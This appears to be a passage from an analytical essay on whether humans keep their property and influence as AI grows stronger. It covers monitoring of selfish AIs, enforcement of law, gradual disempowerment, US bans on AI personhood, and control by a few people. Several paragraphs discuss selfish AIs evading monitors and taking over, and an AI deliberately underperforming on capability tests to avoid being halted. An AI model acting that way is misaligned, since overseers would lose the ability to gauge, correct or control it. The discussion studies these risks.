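Even adequate care may not last, because caring AIs keep less. Suppose they leave people a fifth of their resources, selfish AIs leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. If a selfish AI loses half its resources when caught, monitors must catch at least 40 per cent of selfish AIs to stop them from spreading. If only caring AIs monitor honestly, the chance of catching a selfish AI falls as selfish AIs multiply. If that chance starts at 90 per cent, selfish AIs take over once they hold more than about 56 per cent of the AIs' resources.

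### Who would enforce the law?

Hanson would rely on shared law instead of shared values. Mohseni replies that someone must enforce that law after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, it matters whether that AI cares about people, and a constraint inside the AI is itself a form of alignment. Relying on law therefore leaves open whether the enforcer will protect people. The law on children's property has the same difficulty, since a guardian's duty protects a child only if somebody checks the accounts.

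This reply gives too little attention to enforcers with selfish reasons to protect owners. AIs that need property law among themselves might protect human owners to keep that law intact, as Assadi argues. In Mohseni's model, damage to that law would count as a cost of conflict, and it would have to be large. Suppose a collapse of property law would destroy the AI's entire output. A fully independent and indifferent AI would leave people a fifth of resources only if taking it carried more than a 20 per cent risk of that collapse. If people needed a fiftieth, a risk of just over 2 per cent would be enough. The history of expropriated minorities is too limited to rule out either figure, but 2 per cent is much more plausible.

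Thompson's patient tax collector and the trade that Salib and Goldstein propose both depend on people having something to offer. Mohseni therefore recommends that, while people can still stop the transition, they build devices that bind AIs to future terms. Later, people would have to bargain for such a device from a weaker position, and the AI might be able to get around it.

People also need to know when they are about to lose their leverage. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has reason to do badly on tests deliberately. Even an aligned AI may hide its ability if it expects to do good, so catching an AI doing this would not show that it was hostile.

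### Why a strong AI might leave people alone

Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing view, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them, because people get in its way less often as they control less of the world. Hunter-gatherers today have no armies and don't set trade rules, so hardly anyone gains by fighting them.

Barnett's argument is a good reason to expect few wars over control, but groups also fight over resources. Colonists in Tasmania fought hunter-gatherers because they wanted grass for their sheep. The argument is strongest if AIs have satiable goals, which a limited amount of resources can fulfil. For example, an AI that wants to prove a list of theorems may have no use for more land.

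Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. In the runs where the AI's goal did not become more valuable to it as its capability grew, no case required near-perfect alignment. When the AI was very independent, bargained hard and could badly hurt people in a conflict, the median alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51. But people may also want the power to correct an AI, which threatens even a modest goal. The more reliably they could correct it, the more it would have to care about them to allow this.

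Slow integration could also help. If AIs spent decades working under existing contracts, they would have a large stake in the legal system before they became strong enough to replace it, and people would have more time to notice abuses. But slow change doesn't guarantee protection, since London's aldermen spent the orphans' money a little each year until it was gone.

AIs might also learn respect for property from people. Whether they would keep it depends partly on why people have it. If societies adopted property rules because the rules help strangers cooperate, AIs that must cooperate might adopt them for the same reason. But if most people follow the rules because they want to look good to those they respect, an AI without that desire might follow them only while someone could punish it. An AI could also learn human values accurately and still exclude human owners from protection, much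 as the Parliament that freed the slaves compensated the slaveholders but not the slaves.

### Losing property without a theft

People could lose most of what they have without an AI breaking any law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Labour earns about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AIs do the work, most people lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what companies produce.

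Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but own a shrinking share of the economy and no longer direct it. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Suppose a retired woman has an income of $50,000 a year and spends $20,000 of it on rent, food and electricity. Economic growth doubles her income to $100,000, but data centres and solar farms compete for land, and the same necessities now cost $120,000. She can no longer afford them, even though everyone who owed her money has paid in full. Her neighbour who owns a farm may have become very rich, so this danger is greatest for people who rent their homes and have little capital.

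A wealth tax can also impoverish humans while AIs grow richer, even if everyone pays the same rate. At 5 per cent a year, an AI whose investments earn 30 per cent still gains, while a person whose savings earn 3 per cent loses about half of them in thirty-five years, even if she spends nothing. A uniform tax usually protects the weak because the strong pay it too, but that protection fails when the strong can easily afford a rate that ruins the weak.

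The general-rule argument does not apply to losses from higher rents or equal tax rates. Neither breaks a rule that AIs rely on, so other owners would have no reason for alarm. Similarly, some English smallholders kept their titles under enclosure but could not pay for the fences.

Voters could demand subsidies or lower taxes, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would need citizens less, and the companies paying those taxes could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Dictators have paid pensions, which shows that governments sometimes support people without needing their votes, but those retirees had children who worked and served in the army.

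*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep their leverage. A stall after companies had stopped needing them would help them much less.

### What an AI may own in late 2026

American law treats AI systems as property, and an AI cannot own anything in its own name. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or bodies of water. *Utah HB 249* defines legal personhood to include the rights of both companies and individuals.

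The early bans concerned more than AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes an Idaho legislator's 2022 warning about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Newer bills mention property explicitly. An Ohio bill would stop AIs from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before the end of 2026.

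Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which calls such laws premature. But most of the state's attempts to regulate AI stalled that session (Eger, 2026, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which counts bills in twelve states since 2022, also argues that lawmakers should avoid lasting decisions for now.

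An AI can still manage property for a human or a company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons. They propose an "A-corp", a company that AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, so the AIs would have something to lose by breaking the law. The Utah ban might not prevent A-corps, since the legal person would be the company rather than the AIs.

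Bans on AI ownership keep wealth in human hands for as long as people can enforce them. They also make property rights depend on whether the owner is a human or an AI, which could make it easier for AIs to write a similar rule against humans later. A-corps would give AIs some stake in the existing law, but AIs that managed all the property without owning any might not think the human owners' titles were worth defending.

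### When a few people control the AI

The AI might remain a tool that does whatever its controllers want, rather than having its own goals as assumed so far. In that case, Mohseni treats the controllers as the strong party, and α measures how much they care about everyone else.

A small group can also keep leverage over an AI after the rest of humanity has lost it. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control the computing that the AI depends on. An indifferent AI leaves them at least as well off as before until its independence reaches 0.92. For everyone else to do as well, the AI already needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is 0.5. Mohseni assumes that the majority bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. This assumption determines the result, but it is reasonable because people who can easily replace one another as suppliers bargain badly.

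Human controllers would have relatives and friends among the weak, and their own grandchildren might lose the family's power. Their appetites might also be easier to satisfy than an AI's open-ended goal. But English landlords had the same sympathies and still took the commons. Past rulers needed workers to tax and armed followers, who could turn on them. A ruler with machine soldiers and workers would need neither. If several people controlled rival AIs, they would probably want secure property among themselves, but they could have that without protecting everyone else. In Díaz's Mexico, favoured bankers had secure property while villagers lost their land.

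How much the controllers of far stronger AI would do out of conscience to keep everyone else well off might depend on the cost. If it took 2 per cent of all resources, their sacrifice would be close to the one Britain made to end the slave trade, which was about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. If it took 20 per cent, the sacrifice would be about eleven times as large as Britain's. British governments also acted under pressure from voters, whom the controllers could ignore.
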